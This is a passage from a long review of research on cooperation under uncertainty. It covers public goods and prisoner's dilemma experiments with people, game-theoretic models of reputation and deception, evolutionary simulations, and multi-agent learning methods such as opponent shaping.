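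The temptation to lie was small in this version, because others' contributions were worthless when f was 0. If everyone else was honest and followed the majority, a player who falsely reported a low signal gained about 14 per cent of the endowment on average. The researchers raised this gain to 26 per cent by changing the two factors to 0.9 and 2.4, and to 28 per cent in another version by making the signals less accurate. Players lied significantly more in both of these versions, and communication helped less.

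Earlier experiments that Cox and Stoddard review show that many people dislike lying, so the students' trust was mostly justified. But the workshop agents lose nothing by sending a misleading message, and the signalling term rewards them only for linking symbols to readings.

### Can honesty be made to pay?

Cox and Stoddard found signs that dishonesty damages trust. They called a player's behaviour suspicious if the player reported a high signal, was not contradicted by both other players, and then kept the coins. After a group member did this, the odds that a player would contribute when most of their information was high fell to about a quarter of their previous level. The effect was similar with the narrower range of factors, but not statistically clear with weaker signals.

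An agent with a memory could check messages more reliably, because its payoff after contributing reveals f. Suppose the uncertain agent believes its partner until it catches a lie, then uses only its own readings. An informed agent gains 0.54 coins per round from being honest and believed, but a lie at f = 1.5 gains it 3 coins at once. Honesty is then the better choice only if the chance of another round is at least 0.85, far above the one-third that reciprocity needs at this f. A public record of honesty could replace repeated meetings, but the workshop agents had neither.

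Verification before the decision would work faster. An informed agent that could prove the value of f would do so whenever f was above 2, so its partner could take silence as a sign that f was low.

Binding promises address uncertainty about the sender's action rather than about the game. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) found that talk reduced but did not eliminate people's doubt about what their partner would do. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reported an experiment in which strangers cooperated less when they could publicly commit to an action. In a single round of the linear game, even a credible promise would change the partner's best action only if it also revealed something about f.

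A costly signal can reveal f. Suppose the informed agent moves first and its partner sees whether it contributes. If the partner will follow, the leader loses 4 − 2f coins by contributing and gains 2f from the partner's contribution, so it comes out ahead whenever f is above 1. At f = 0.5, the leader would lose 3 coins to gain 1, so it keeps its coins. At 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, it contributes. These three factors average 2.5, so the partner can expect to gain by following unless its own reading of f is extremely low. Both agents would then usually contribute in exactly the three games where contributions create value.

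At f = 1.5, the partner is still somewhat misled, because it gets 6 coins by following and would get 7 by keeping its coins. But it would have only 4 if neither agent contributed. In their review of experiments on leading by example, Cox and Stoddard report that people tend to follow an informed leader who contributes. When leaders could use cheap talk instead, they often described an intermediate return as a high one. In the workshop experiments, all agents acted at the same time, so the informed agent could send symbols but could not lead by example.

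## What if the doubt is about the other agents rather than the game?

Suppose two selfish agents know that f is 1.5 and that they will play exactly 200 rounds. In the last round, neither has any reason to contribute, so both keep their coins. Nothing they do in round 199 can change that, so they keep their coins then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. (The threshold for repeated meetings doesn't apply here, because it assumes that another round is always possible.) Yet in many experiments with games of fixed length, both players cooperate for at least some time. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that rational players can also cooperate this way if they are slightly unsure what kind of partner they have.

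### Why a selfish player imitates a cooperator

In their main model, player B believes there is a probability q that player A follows tit-for-tat, starting with a contribution. Otherwise, A is selfish and rational, like B. The effect already appears in a three-round game at f = 1.5, where a contribution costs the giver 1 coin and brings the partner 3. In this example, q is 0.4.

- In round 3, B and a selfish A keep their coins. A tit-for-tat A copies what B did in round 2.
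- In round 2, a selfish A keeps its coins, because B will keep in round 3 whatever happens. B contributes if A contributed in round 1, since it pays 1 coin for a 40 per cent chance of getting 3 in the next round. If A kept its coins in round 1, B knows that A is selfish and keeps its own.
- In round 1, a selfish A would save 1 coin by keeping but lose B's contribution in round 2, worth 3. It therefore contributes. B contributes too, for the same reason as in round 2.

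A selfish A earns 6, 7 and 4 coins, or 17 in total. It would have earned 15 by keeping its coins from the start, and 12 if B had known it was selfish. Even B, which A exploited in round 2, ends up with 13 coins rather than 12.

With three rounds, q has to exceed one third. In a longer game a much smaller q is enough, because B can contribute until A first keeps its coins and then stop for good. Compared with mutual keeping, this strategy gains B 2 coins in every round against a tit-for-tat player and loses it at most 1 coin in total against a selfish one. With n rounds left, B gains at least 2qn − 1 coins on average, which is 9 coins if q is 0.05 and n is 100. A selfish A wants to keep B unsure, since neither player will contribute again once A has shown that it is selfish.

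With the payoffs at f = 1.5, the general formula of Kreps and colleagues implies that a selfish A plays exactly like a tit-for-tat player while more than 2 + 5/q rounds remain. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for both, nobody keeps any coins while more than 3 + 5/q rounds remain. For q = 0.1 that is 53 rounds, however long the game is, so at least the first 147 of 200 rounds are fully cooperative. For q = 0.01 it is 503 rounds, so the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a 200-round game. The bound is loose, though. Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which it allows ten rounds of defection although only the last round should have any.

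Only some kinds of doubt support cooperation. If A might be an agent that always contributes, that possibility gives B no reason to contribute, because B's moves would not affect A's. Doubt about a partner's payoffs can support cooperation, but less reliably. In a second model, each player thinks the other may prefer mutual cooperation to free-riding. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one equilibrium among others, and it disappears if only one player is in doubt.

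Cooperation can emerge even if B knows that A is selfish, as long as A is unsure whether B knows. A still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because doing so benefits B. As in global games, the outcome can depend on what agents believe about each other's beliefs.

Andreoni and Miller tested the model with people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicts behaviour well. The model takes the doubt as given, but Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, derives it from an evolutionary process in which rational and tit-for-tat players coexist. Tit-for-tat players may not last in every such process. In Nachbar's (1989) simulations for *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, cooperation eventually died out, although it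 could survive in part for long periods.

### Inferring a partner's aims from its actions

B's reasoning works only if A's keeping its coins even once proves that A is selfish. With noisy readings it would not, because a well-meaning partner might also keep its coins after a low reading. Noise would also make a contribution weaker evidence of goodwill.

Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be selfish or to care about the pair's total payoff, and that the partner can't expect any later reward. If f is 1.5 and the partner knows it, one contribution shows that the partner cares about the total, since a selfish partner would never contribute. If the partner instead observes f with noise of σ = 2, a rational selfish partner contributes by mistake 40 per cent of the time, while a caring one always contributes. One contribution then raises the probability that the partner is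 caring only from 50 to 71 per cent, though five in a row raise it to 99. At f = 3.5 with the same noise, a selfish partner contributes 77 per cent of the time, and five contributions in a row raise the probability only to 78 per cent. An agent that meets each partner once would learn very little about whether that partner is selfish.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same kind of inference without fixing the possible aims in advance. From recorded actions, it searches for the reward function that would make a learner most likely to act that way. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) applied it to 50,390 decisions that 2,938 people made in repeated public goods games. In their model, the state is the other members' average contribution and the action is the person's own contribution. They assume that each person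 has hidden intentions, each with its own reward function, and switches between them with some probability from one round to the next.

Hausladen and colleagues grouped people by how their contributions changed over time, matching similar patterns even if they occurred in different rounds. In the ten-round games this gave six groups, including lasting free-riders, lasting cooperators, and people who cooperated at first and then abruptly stopped. They then fitted a model with two intentions, roughly cooperating and defecting. Their main new finding is a type they call Switchers, who made up 21.4 per cent of all participants and changed intention in 39 to 48 per cent of rounds. They conclude that players should be patient with a partner that defects, because a Switcher often cooperates again soon afterwards.

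The data can't show that Switchers have intentions, though patience may still be good advice. The researchers describe this type as switching about half the time, showing almost no link between one round and the next, and responding little to others. A person who tossed a coin every round would fit the same description. The evidence for a second intention is also mixed. Adding one to the model improved predictions on held-out data, but the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and should be low, rose by 75.

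The groups are also loose. They account for 29.5 per cent of the variation between trajectories, and 26.9 per cent of participants in the ten-round games were closer to another group than to their own. When the researchers repeated the grouping on random subsets, the overall division hardly changed, but participants were placed in their usual group only 29.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. These two results are hard to reconcile unless the group labels were switched between repetitions.

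A harder problem is that errors can look like preferences when we fit a reward function. Hausladen and colleagues note that economists still disagree about how much people contribute out of concern for others and how much because they misunderstand the game. Likewise, in the extended public goods game, an agent that contributes at f = 1.5 because it observed a value of 3 looks just like an agent that contributes because it cares about its partner.

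Even without errors, an observer learns little from contributions at a single value of f. A partner that contributes at f = 1.5 pays 1 to give 3, so it must value the other player's coins at least a third as much as its own, but this choice sets no upper limit on that weight. If the same partner keeps its coins at f = 1.2, where it would pay 1.6 to give 2.4, the weight is at most two thirds. A changing f would therefore help an observer to measure a partner's aims, provided the partner knows f. In the human experiments, f stayed constant and contributing was always costly to the individual. The method was also applied to finished games by many people, whereas an agent would have to infer its partner's aims early enough to act on them.

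### Learning the habits of a population

An agent may instead be able to watch other members of a population play before it joins them. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (AAMAS 2025), Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin asked how much it would have to watch. The newcomer and a member of the population play the same game for T rounds, and each has a private type that determines its payoffs. The newcomer wants its partner to do nearly as well as the partner would with another member. The researchers make two assumptions about the members.

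- They are *consistent*. Whatever the partner does, a member's average payoff is, with high probability, almost as high as the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves.
- They are *compatible*. When two members meet, both do about as well as in some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both.

Neither consistency nor compatibility is enough alone. Members that are only consistent may settle on a poor outcome and reveal nothing about their types, so even unlimited data doesn't help. Members that are only compatible may begin with a secret handshake and spend the rest of the game punishing anyone who gets it wrong. The newcomer then has to copy the handshake perfectly, and the data it needs grow exponentially with the handshake's length.

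If both assumptions hold, the newcomer can imitate the members for a short phase of m rounds and then commit to a fixed way of playing, chosen from the combinations of moves that occurred in that phase. A consistent partner will adapt to it. The partner's average shortfall per round, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is then at most

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{N^{2(m+1)}\, m \log K}{K}\right\} + \varepsilon_1 + \delta_1 + \frac{T-m}{T}\,(\varepsilon_0+\delta_0)$$

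where N is the number of actions and K is the number of recorded games. The first term is the cost of imperfect imitation. The ε₁ and δ₁ measure how far pairs of members fall short of being compatible, and ε₀ and δ₀ how far each falls short of being consistent.

The newcomer needs enough data to copy the opening, but not the whole game. With two actions and an opening of three rounds, the first term falls to 0.1 after about 87,000 recorded games. With four rounds it takes about 540,000, and copying a whole game of 20 rounds would take about 3 × 10¹⁶. More data can't reduce the other terms, which depend on the population and are larger in short games because members have less time to adapt. For a standard learning rule that the paper uses as an example, average regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.04 over 200 rounds, but the limit rises to 0.19 over ten.

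The theorem counts (4, 4) as successful cooperation at f = 1.5, because the only Nash equilibrium of one round is for both players to keep their coins. It also excludes populations of conditional cooperators, because an agent that contributes at f = 1.5 could always have earned one more coin per round against the same moves, so it isn't consistent. The theorem is useful for coordination, as in a stag hunt or at f = 3.5, where members already have a self-interested reason to reach the better outcome, but it doesn't help them escape a prisoner's dilemma.

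### Agents that anticipate their partner's learning

In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, a method for agents that, unlike independent learners, expect their partner to learn too. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies, and J₁ and J₂ the expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes φ₁ to raise J₁(φ₁, φ₂). In the simplest form of LOLA, the agent instead tries to raise

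$$J_1(\varphi_1,\ \varphi_2 + \Delta\varphi_2), \qquad \Delta\varphi_2 = \alpha\,\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial \varphi_2}$$

where Δφ₂ is the next learning step that it expects its partner to take. That step depends on φ₁. If the agent always keeps its coins, its partner learns to keep too. If it contributes only after its partner has contributed, the partner's next step is towards contributing, and LOLA counts this as a benefit of the agent's own policy. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners end up defecting.

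LOLA requires knowledge of how its partner learns, and its calculations are noisy. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) removed the need to know how the partner learns. Their agent remembers many successive episodes with the same partner, so it can detect how the partner changes. The partner learns from batches of parallel episodes, so a single action has little effect on the partner's next update, but the updated policy then plays in every episode of the next batch. The new method credits each action for its effect on all those later episodes. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current episode, and a group the researchers trained with it ended up defecting.

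The researchers also explain why such selfish agents cooperate. The agents first learn to extort ordinary learners. For example, at f = 1.5 an agent might contribute 60 per cent of the time after its partner has contributed, and never otherwise. A partner that always contributes then averages 4.8 coins, more than the 4 it gets by always keeping its coins, so it learns to contribute. The extorting agent averages 6.4. When two extorting agents meet, each contribution costs an agent 1 coin but earns it 1.8 on average from the other's reply, so both gain by contributing more often, which turns their extortion into cooperation.

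Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other only when they also trained with ordinary learners; otherwise they defected. The payoffs in these experiments have a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, as in the public goods game at f = 4/3. The results were similar in CleanUp-lite, a small grid world where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and agents can briefly freeze each other with a beam. Agents trained with the new method earned more than those trained with earlier methods, used the beam less and shared the cleaning more evenly.

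*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the division into ordinary and learning-aware agents is unnecessary. Its agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against other learners and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen rules. They weren't told which opponent they faced, but they learned to work it out from the first rounds and adapt within the same game, without changing their networks' weights. An agent that adapts like this can be extorted, so its partners learned to extort it, and mutual extortion again led to cooperation.

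Cooperation collapsed when the researchers told the agents whom they were facing, and also when agents trained without the random opponents. Doubt about the partner was therefore essential to cooperation, as in the 1982 model, but here it worked by forcing agents to remain responsive rather than by giving a selfish player somebody to imitate. Cooperation was less secure with one of the two learning algorithms, a standard actor-critic method. In a separate test that began with two extorting agents, those trained with this method started to cooperate but in some runs later returned to defection.

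Other recent methods reduce what an agent must know about its partner or extend shaping to new settings:

- Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to produce the learning rule itself. In use, the rule needs only the agent's own experience and payoff table. It achieved the best average score in a tournament of five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt.
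- Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned pairs of small language models. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. A model that kept a running tally of outcomes over several episodes learned to exploit its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, and to improve joint results in a stag hunt.
- Advantage Alignment, a method that *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes, reinforces actions that help a partner if things have recently gone better than expected for the agent, and discourages them if things have gone worse. It can handle more than two agents and incomplete observations.

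### Known payoffs and long acquaintance

These methods deal with doubt about the partner under conditions that remove most of the other difficulties.

| Work | What agents know about payoffs | Contact with one partner |
|---|---|---|
| Bandyopadhyay and colleagues | Own payoffs, but not the partner's | T rounds (theory only) |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Learned from exact rewards under fixed rules | Many rounds over several episodes |
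| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Stated in the prompt | 5 episodes of 20 rounds |
| Weis and colleagues | Learned from exact rewards under fixed rules | 100 rounds |
| Lee and colleagues | Own payoff table supplied | 100 matches in each training run |

None of these studies gives agents noisy readings of a changing f or tests partners that meet only once or twice. The private payoffs in the AAMAS result come closest to uncertain incentives, but each agent still knows what its own actions are worth.

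Learning-aware agents might cope well with an uncertain f if they had time to learn it, because they remain selfish. At f = 0.5, a contribution costs 3 coins and a partner that repays it can return only 1, so shaping can't make contributing worthwhile for a selfish learner. Labels and altered rewards, by contrast, both increased wasteful contributions at this value. But agents would have to distinguish a partner that is exploiting them from one that has misread the game, and the earlier example suggests that this takes several rounds even when the observer knows f.

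Rare encounters are a more basic obstacle. In a population of ten agents matched at random, an agent that teaches a partner to contribute receives only a ninth of that partner's later contributions, and the other eight receive the rest.

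## Does uncertainty also lower cooperation in evolutionary models and human groups?

The trained agents in the extended public goods game were too cautious when they couldn't observe f clearly, but a few small neural networks are too few to support a general claim. Other researchers have studied similar uncertainty in simulated populations of competing strategies and in public goods games played by paid students. If uncertainty about incentives generally discourages cooperation, it should do so in these studies too.

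As the rational benchmark showed, noise makes games harder to tell apart, which can by itself raise or lower cooperation. A fall in cooperation must therefore be larger than this difficulty can explain before it shows that uncertainty has a further effect.

### When nobody knows the state of the environment

In evolutionary game theory, agents don't estimate the value of their actions. Each agent follows a strategy, and strategies that earn more spread because others copy them. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, simulated this process in a population of 100. From time to time, a random player compares its average payoff π with the payoff π′ of another player, and copies that player's strategy with probability

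$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi'-\pi)}}$$

The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 10, a player has a 73 per cent chance of copying somebody who earns 0.1 more. At β = 0, payoffs don't matter and the chance is always 50 per cent. Players occasionally switch to a random strategy instead of copying, which keeps new strategies coming in.

In Kleshnina and colleagues' model, each pair plays infinitely many rounds in an environment that is either rich or poor, and the players' moves influence which state comes next. In the main examples, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 1.8 in the rich state or 1.3 in the poor one. These benefits correspond to f = 1.29 and f = 1.13 in the two-player public goods game, so both states are prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers compared players who see the state and both previous moves with players who see only the moves. Players who don't see the state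 may not know how much cooperating is worth, but it always helps the partner and costs the cooperator.

Two games with almost the same rules gave opposite results. In one, any defection in the rich state makes the environment poor for one round, after which it recovers whatever the players do. For players who cannot see the state, the only strategy that could sustain cooperation is win-stay, lose-shift, which answers a defection with one round of mutual defection. A defector earns 1.8 in the first round and 0 in the second, more than the 1.6 it would have earned by cooperating in both, so cooperation collapses. Seeing the state helps in this game because it lets players punish for longer. They can use a variant of the strategy that defects for two rounds and resumes cooperation in the poor state, so a defector earns 2.1 over four rounds instead of 3.2.

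In the other game, a poor environment recovers only if at least one player cooperates. Even under ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, the environment is still poor when the players resume cooperation, so a defector earns 2.1 over three rounds instead of 2.4. Uninformed players therefore keep using this strategy and cooperate most of the time. Informed players cooperate slightly less because they have many strategies that do almost as well. The population drifts between these, and some are easier for defectors to exploit.

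Ignorance also helped in a game where a poor environment has only a 20 per cent chance of recovering after each round of mutual cooperation. Uninformed players almost always adopted win-stay, lose-shift, which keeps cooperating until the environment recovers. Informed players often adopted a more demanding version, which cooperates only every other round while the environment is poor. Once that version was common, unconditional defectors could begin to spread. Players did better without information that would have let them be more selective, as did the agents of Weis and colleagues, which stopped cooperating when told whom they faced.

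To see how typical these cases are, Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 games in which the moves and the current state fully determine the next state. When payoffs barely influenced copying, information raised cooperation in 16 games, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in 32. When payoffs had more influence, information helped in a clear majority of the games where it made a difference. Ignorance had a sizeable benefit in only two games at any strength of influence. Information also helped in most of the 46,656 games with random transitions that they tested.

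So ignorance usually lowers cooperation in these models because it limits how players can respond to each other. In a single round, a selfish player would defect in both states, so knowing the state wouldn't change its choice. The trained agents in the extended game lacked this mechanism because they couldn't remember their partner's moves. Kleshnina and colleagues also compare only perfect knowledge with none, and leave imperfect signals, such as noisy readings of f, to later work.

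### When agents misjudge how well others are doing

Agents that learn by copying others may misjudge how much those others earn, an uncertainty that independent learners don't face. In *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a donation game where an institution rewards cooperators and fines defectors. They asked how large the incentives have to be, and how much they cost the institution, when players see other people's payoffs incorrectly.

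In one of the paper's numerical examples, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, and the institution splits an incentive u equally between the reward and the fine. If players see payoffs accurately, cooperation spreads when u exceeds 1. Suppose instead that cooperators see defectors' payoffs as half their true size, while defectors see cooperators' payoffs as 10 per cent smaller than they are. The paper's equation then implies that an incentive of 0.88 is enough if half the population already cooperates. If almost nobody cooperates, the incentive has to exceed 1.12. In that case the fines give almost everyone a negative payoff, and cooperators who see only half of a defector's loss think defecting is better than it is.

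Wang and colleagues conclude that observation errors can reduce the total cost of establishing cooperation, and they derive conditions for this. However, the errors they model are fixed biases. If both groups misjudge each other by the same percentage, the required incentive is still 1. Random errors that average zero would also cancel out in their main analysis, because it assumes weak selection and a chance of copying that rises in proportion to the observed payoff difference. The savings therefore come from a bias that makes cooperation look relatively attractive, so they are weak evidence about agents that are merely unsure.

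### A target that the group may miss

So far, every contribution has produced some benefit, but in the collective-risk dilemma, contributions help only if the group gives enough in total. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues modelled a six-player version in *Modeling behavioral experiments on uncertainty and cooperation with population-based reinforcement learning* (2021). Each player starts with 20 coins and gives 0, 1 or 2 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group gives at least 60 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

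A player who gives a fair share of 10 coins in a successful group keeps 10 coins for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 20 coins with probability 1 − p. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if p exceeds one half, but it is an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing at any p. Above one half, the game resembles a stag hunt, because a player has reason to contribute only if enough others do.

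The researchers varied three things that they call uncertainty:

- *Impact uncertainty* is the probability p of losing everything if the group misses the target.
- With *threshold uncertainty*, the target is a random number that the players don't know.
- With *timing uncertainty*, the number of rounds is random, with an average of ten.

The name "impact uncertainty" is misleading. Fernández Domingos and colleagues write that more of it increases success, but a 90 per cent chance of disaster is less uncertain than a 50 per cent chance. Groups give more when the probability of disaster, p, is high because the threat is greater.

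Their agents learned by a variant of Q-learning. For each round, an agent estimates the value of giving 0, 1 or 2 coins, and it updates the estimates for the moves it made once the game is over. A population of 50 agents went through 10,000 learning steps, each with 1,000 randomly formed groups, so an agent played about 1.2 million games. The researchers then stopped the learning and tested agents from ten separate populations together. (The paper's formula for the learning signal uses the success rate of the whole population instead of the agent's own group. Taken literally, that would give an agent little reason to contribute.)

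Without uncertainty about the target or the number of rounds, no group succeeded when p was below one half, and nearly all succeeded when p was well above 0.7. Agents from populations of six, which always played with the same partners, did much worse when they met strangers. Making either the target or the number of rounds random lowered success at high p and made behaviour more polarised, with fewer agents giving exactly their fair share.

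### Success can fall much more than cooperation

A random target lowers the success rate even if nobody changes their behaviour. For example, if the group gives 60 as before but the target can be anywhere from 48 to 72, the group succeeds only half the time. A random target also explains why groups in the model succeeded more often at low p, where they give little, since the target is sometimes low enough for them to reach. Success rates at different values of p therefore become more similar, but because the target itself varies, not because agents misread it.

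Uncertainty about the target also weakens the incentive to give. With a known target of 60, a single coin can decide whether the group succeeds. With a target between 48 and 72, one more coin raises the chance of success by only about 4 percentage points. A new calculation from the paper's payoff formula, with p at 0.9, gives an equilibrium for selfish players in which each contributes about 9.3 coins instead of 10, but the group succeeds only a third of the time instead of every time. Cooperation collapses if the target can be anywhere from 0 to 120, with each player giving only about 1 coin.

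People responded less drastically in an experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues reanalysed. When groups could communicate and knew the target, they all reached it. In the uncertain conditions, the target was a random multiple of 20 between 0 and 240. Six of ten groups gave at least 100, and two gave at least 120. In the reanalysis, the success rate was 43 per cent, or 36 per cent when players weren't told how likely each target was. A group that gave exactly 120 would have succeeded only 54 per cent of the time, so about four fifths of the fall from 100 to 43 per cent would have happened even if every group had kept giving 120.

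Timing uncertainty works differently. In the model, every game lasts long enough for the group to reach the target, so players can avoid the danger by giving early. The difficulty is that they have less time to see whether others are doing their part. Agents trained under this condition gave more in the first half of the game and mostly adjusted to what the others gave, and successful human groups also used reciprocal strategies. (One passage in the paper describes agents giving less when others gave more, but its conclusion and figure caption describe reciprocity.)

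The model matches human behaviour more closely in direction than in degree. At p = 0.9, nearly all its groups succeed when the target and number of rounds are known, but only 50 to 65 per cent of human groups did so without communication. The model also does not describe how people learn during an experiment. Fernández Domingos and colleagues present the trained behaviour as representing the habits people bring to the laboratory.

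### People who don't know what a contribution returns

Experiments with linear public goods games come closer to testing uncertainty about f. Economists usually describe these games by the return, which is the number of coins each member gets for every coin contributed (f/n in the notation used so far). In the typical experiment, the return is fixed in one condition and random with the same average in the other, where players learn its value only after contributing.

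In an early experiment by Dickinson with groups of five, players contributed less when the return was either 0 or 0.714 than when it was always 0.5, although the effect was statistically clear for individuals but not for groups. Gangadharan and Nemes found lower contributions with a return of 0 or 0.6 than with a return of 0.3, whether or not players knew the odds. The effect was much larger in another experiment, with pairs, where players gave an average of 78 coins out of 100 when the return was 0.75 but only 41 when it was equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.1.

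That experiment is the closest human counterpart to the extended public goods game. Its fixed return corresponds to f = 1.5, and its random returns correspond to f = 0.8 and f = 2.2, which fall below and above the mixed-motive range. With random returns, players didn't know whether contributing would destroy value or increase their own earnings.

Levati and Morone (2009), in *Voluntary contributions with risky and uncertain marginal returns*, suspected that the low return of 0.4 was the problem. At that return, players who both gave everything each ended up with 80 of their original 100 coins. So they repeated the experiment with returns of 0.6 and 0.9, where full contribution leaves each player with at least 120 coins. Each condition had 24 pairs of students, who stayed together for ten rounds. A picture of moving red and blue balls represented the draw. One group knew that half the balls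 were red, and another knew only that both colours were present.

Players gave 70.2 coins on average with a fixed return, 68.8 with known odds and 65.5 with unknown odds, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Levati and Morone conclude that uncertainty by itself doesn't discourage contributions. They suggest that people dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, and contribute less when full cooperation could leave them with less than they started with.

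The experiment doesn't fully separate this explanation from ordinary dislike of risk, because the variance of the new returns is also less than a fifth of what it was. If the effect of risk is proportional to variance, as it roughly is in standard models of small risks, the earlier fall of 37 coins would shrink to about 7. The standard deviation of contributions was between about 18 and 23 coins in each condition, so an experiment with 24 pairs could easily miss a difference that small. Players in the earlier experiment who bid more cautiously for lotteries also tended to contribute less, which suggests that dislike of risk had some influence.

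### When each player has a different return

All members of a group had the same return in those experiments. In *Does Uncertainty Deter Provision of Public Goods?*, Boulu-Reshef, Brott and Zylbersztejn (2017) tested returns that could differ between players. 96 students in 24 groups of four played ten rounds with ten coins per round. In half the groups, the return was always 0.525. In the other half, the experimenters drew a separate return for each player in every round, with equal probability anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75, and players decided without knowing their own return or anyone else's.

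Players gave an average of 3.9 coins with the fixed return and 4.1 with random returns (p = 0.770), and contributions declined over time in both conditions. High or low returns in earlier rounds had no detectable effect on what players gave next, so they seem to have understood that the draws were independent. But the experiment was small, and its standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.7 coins (more than 40 per cent) to a rise of about 2.2.

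The result fits Levati and Morone's explanation, because even a player with the lowest return of 0.3 gets 12 coins back if all four players give ten coins each. The table compares the experiments by this worst case.

| Experiment | Fixed return | Random return | Worst case if everyone gives 100 coins | Contributions when random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickinson | 0.5 | 0 or 0.714 | 0 | Lower |
| Gangadharan and Nemes | 0.3 | 0 or 0.6 | 0 | Lower |
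| The earlier experiment with pairs | 0.75 | 0.4 or 1.1 | 80 | Much lower |
| Levati and Morone | 0.75 | 0.6 or 0.9 | 120 | No clear change |
| Boulu-Reshef and colleagues | 0.525 | 0.3 to 0.75 | 120 | No clear change |

Whether players share the same random draw seems to matter less. *Cooperation in a risky world* (Théroude and Zylbersztejn, 2017) compared a random return drawn once for the whole group with returns drawn separately for each member. Neither reduced cooperation, in single rounds or in repeated play. *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2024) found in an online experiment that the threat of a severe loss didn't affect cooperation either.

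Boulu-Reshef and colleagues also review two experiments that withheld only part of the information. Fisher and colleagues told players their own return but not how returns varied among the others, and contributions didn't change. Fischbacher and colleagues told players which returns existed in the group but not which one was theirs, and contributions fell slightly.

### Why a comparison with the average can mislead

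The training study by Orzan and colleagues compared agents that knew f with agents that had noisy readings of the same f. The human experiments instead compare a random f with a fixed f equal to its average, and players get no reading of the random f. A player who cares only about average earnings, whether their own or the group's, should make the same decision in both conditions. Blurring should therefore make no difference here. Levati and Morone found none, and neither did Boulu-Reshef and colleagues. The lower contributions in the other experiments must have another cause, such as dislike of losses or risk, or pessimism about the odds.

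In *When does less information translate into more giving to public goods?*, Aksoy and Krasteva (2020) made a comparison closer to the one in the training study. All their players faced a random return, but only some learned its value before contributing. Each group had three players and the return was either 0.4 or 0.6, so f was 1.2 or 1.8. They had measured each player's generosity beforehand and used it to form more generous and less generous groups.

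Generosity should affect whether a player contributes. Suppose a player values each coin that another member receives at some fraction of a coin of its own. It should contribute if that fraction exceeds one third when f = 1.8, or three quarters when f = 1.2. A player that doesn't know f should act on the average of 1.5 and contribute if the fraction exceeds one half.

Someone who values others' coins at 0.4 of their own therefore gives nothing without information about f, but contributes after learning that f is high. Someone who values them at 0.6 always gives without that information, but stops after learning that f is low. Information should therefore raise average contributions in less generous groups and lower them in more generous ones. Aksoy and Krasteva derive the same prediction from a more general model and report that their experiment supports it.

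The blurring effect also occurs in people. Uninformed players treat both games alike and contribute only when the average return is high enough.

### Which kinds of doubt lower cooperation

Sorted by what is uncertain, the findings look less contradictory.

| What is uncertain | Who is in doubt | Effect | Does blurring explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A return common to the group, compared with its average | Everyone equally | Lower if full contribution can cause a loss, otherwise no clear change | Only the lack of change |
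| Separate returns for each player, compared with their average | Everyone equally | No clear change, or slightly lower | Only the lack of change |
| Other players' returns | Each player knows its own | No change | Not needed, since a player's own return is unaffected |
| The actual return, compared with knowing it | Everyone, or nobody | Depends on the group's generosity | Yes |
| The target | Everyone equally | Lower success, and lower contributions if the range is wide | Only part of the change in success |
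| The number of rounds | Everyone equally | Lower success | No, it makes coordination harder |
| The state of a changing environment | Both players, or neither | Usually lower, sometimes higher | No, it limits how players can reciprocate |

In nearly all these studies, everyone in a group has the same information, whereas each trained agent had its own private reading. Of the human experiments discussed so far, only Cox and Stoddard's gave players private signals of this kind, and it mainly compared groups that could communicate with groups that couldn't.

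The trained agents' excessive caution at f = 3.5 has a partial human parallel. In the experiment with returns of 0.4 and 1.1, each player gained individually from contributing whenever the return was 1.1, yet players gave only 41 coins out of 100. They had good reason to be cautious, since the average f was 1.5 and a selfish player who didn't know the draw should have given nothing. That reason doesn't apply to the trained agents, because the average f in their training was exactly 2 and their readings, though poor, still contained some information about the game.

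## Do populations of language-model agents behave the same way?

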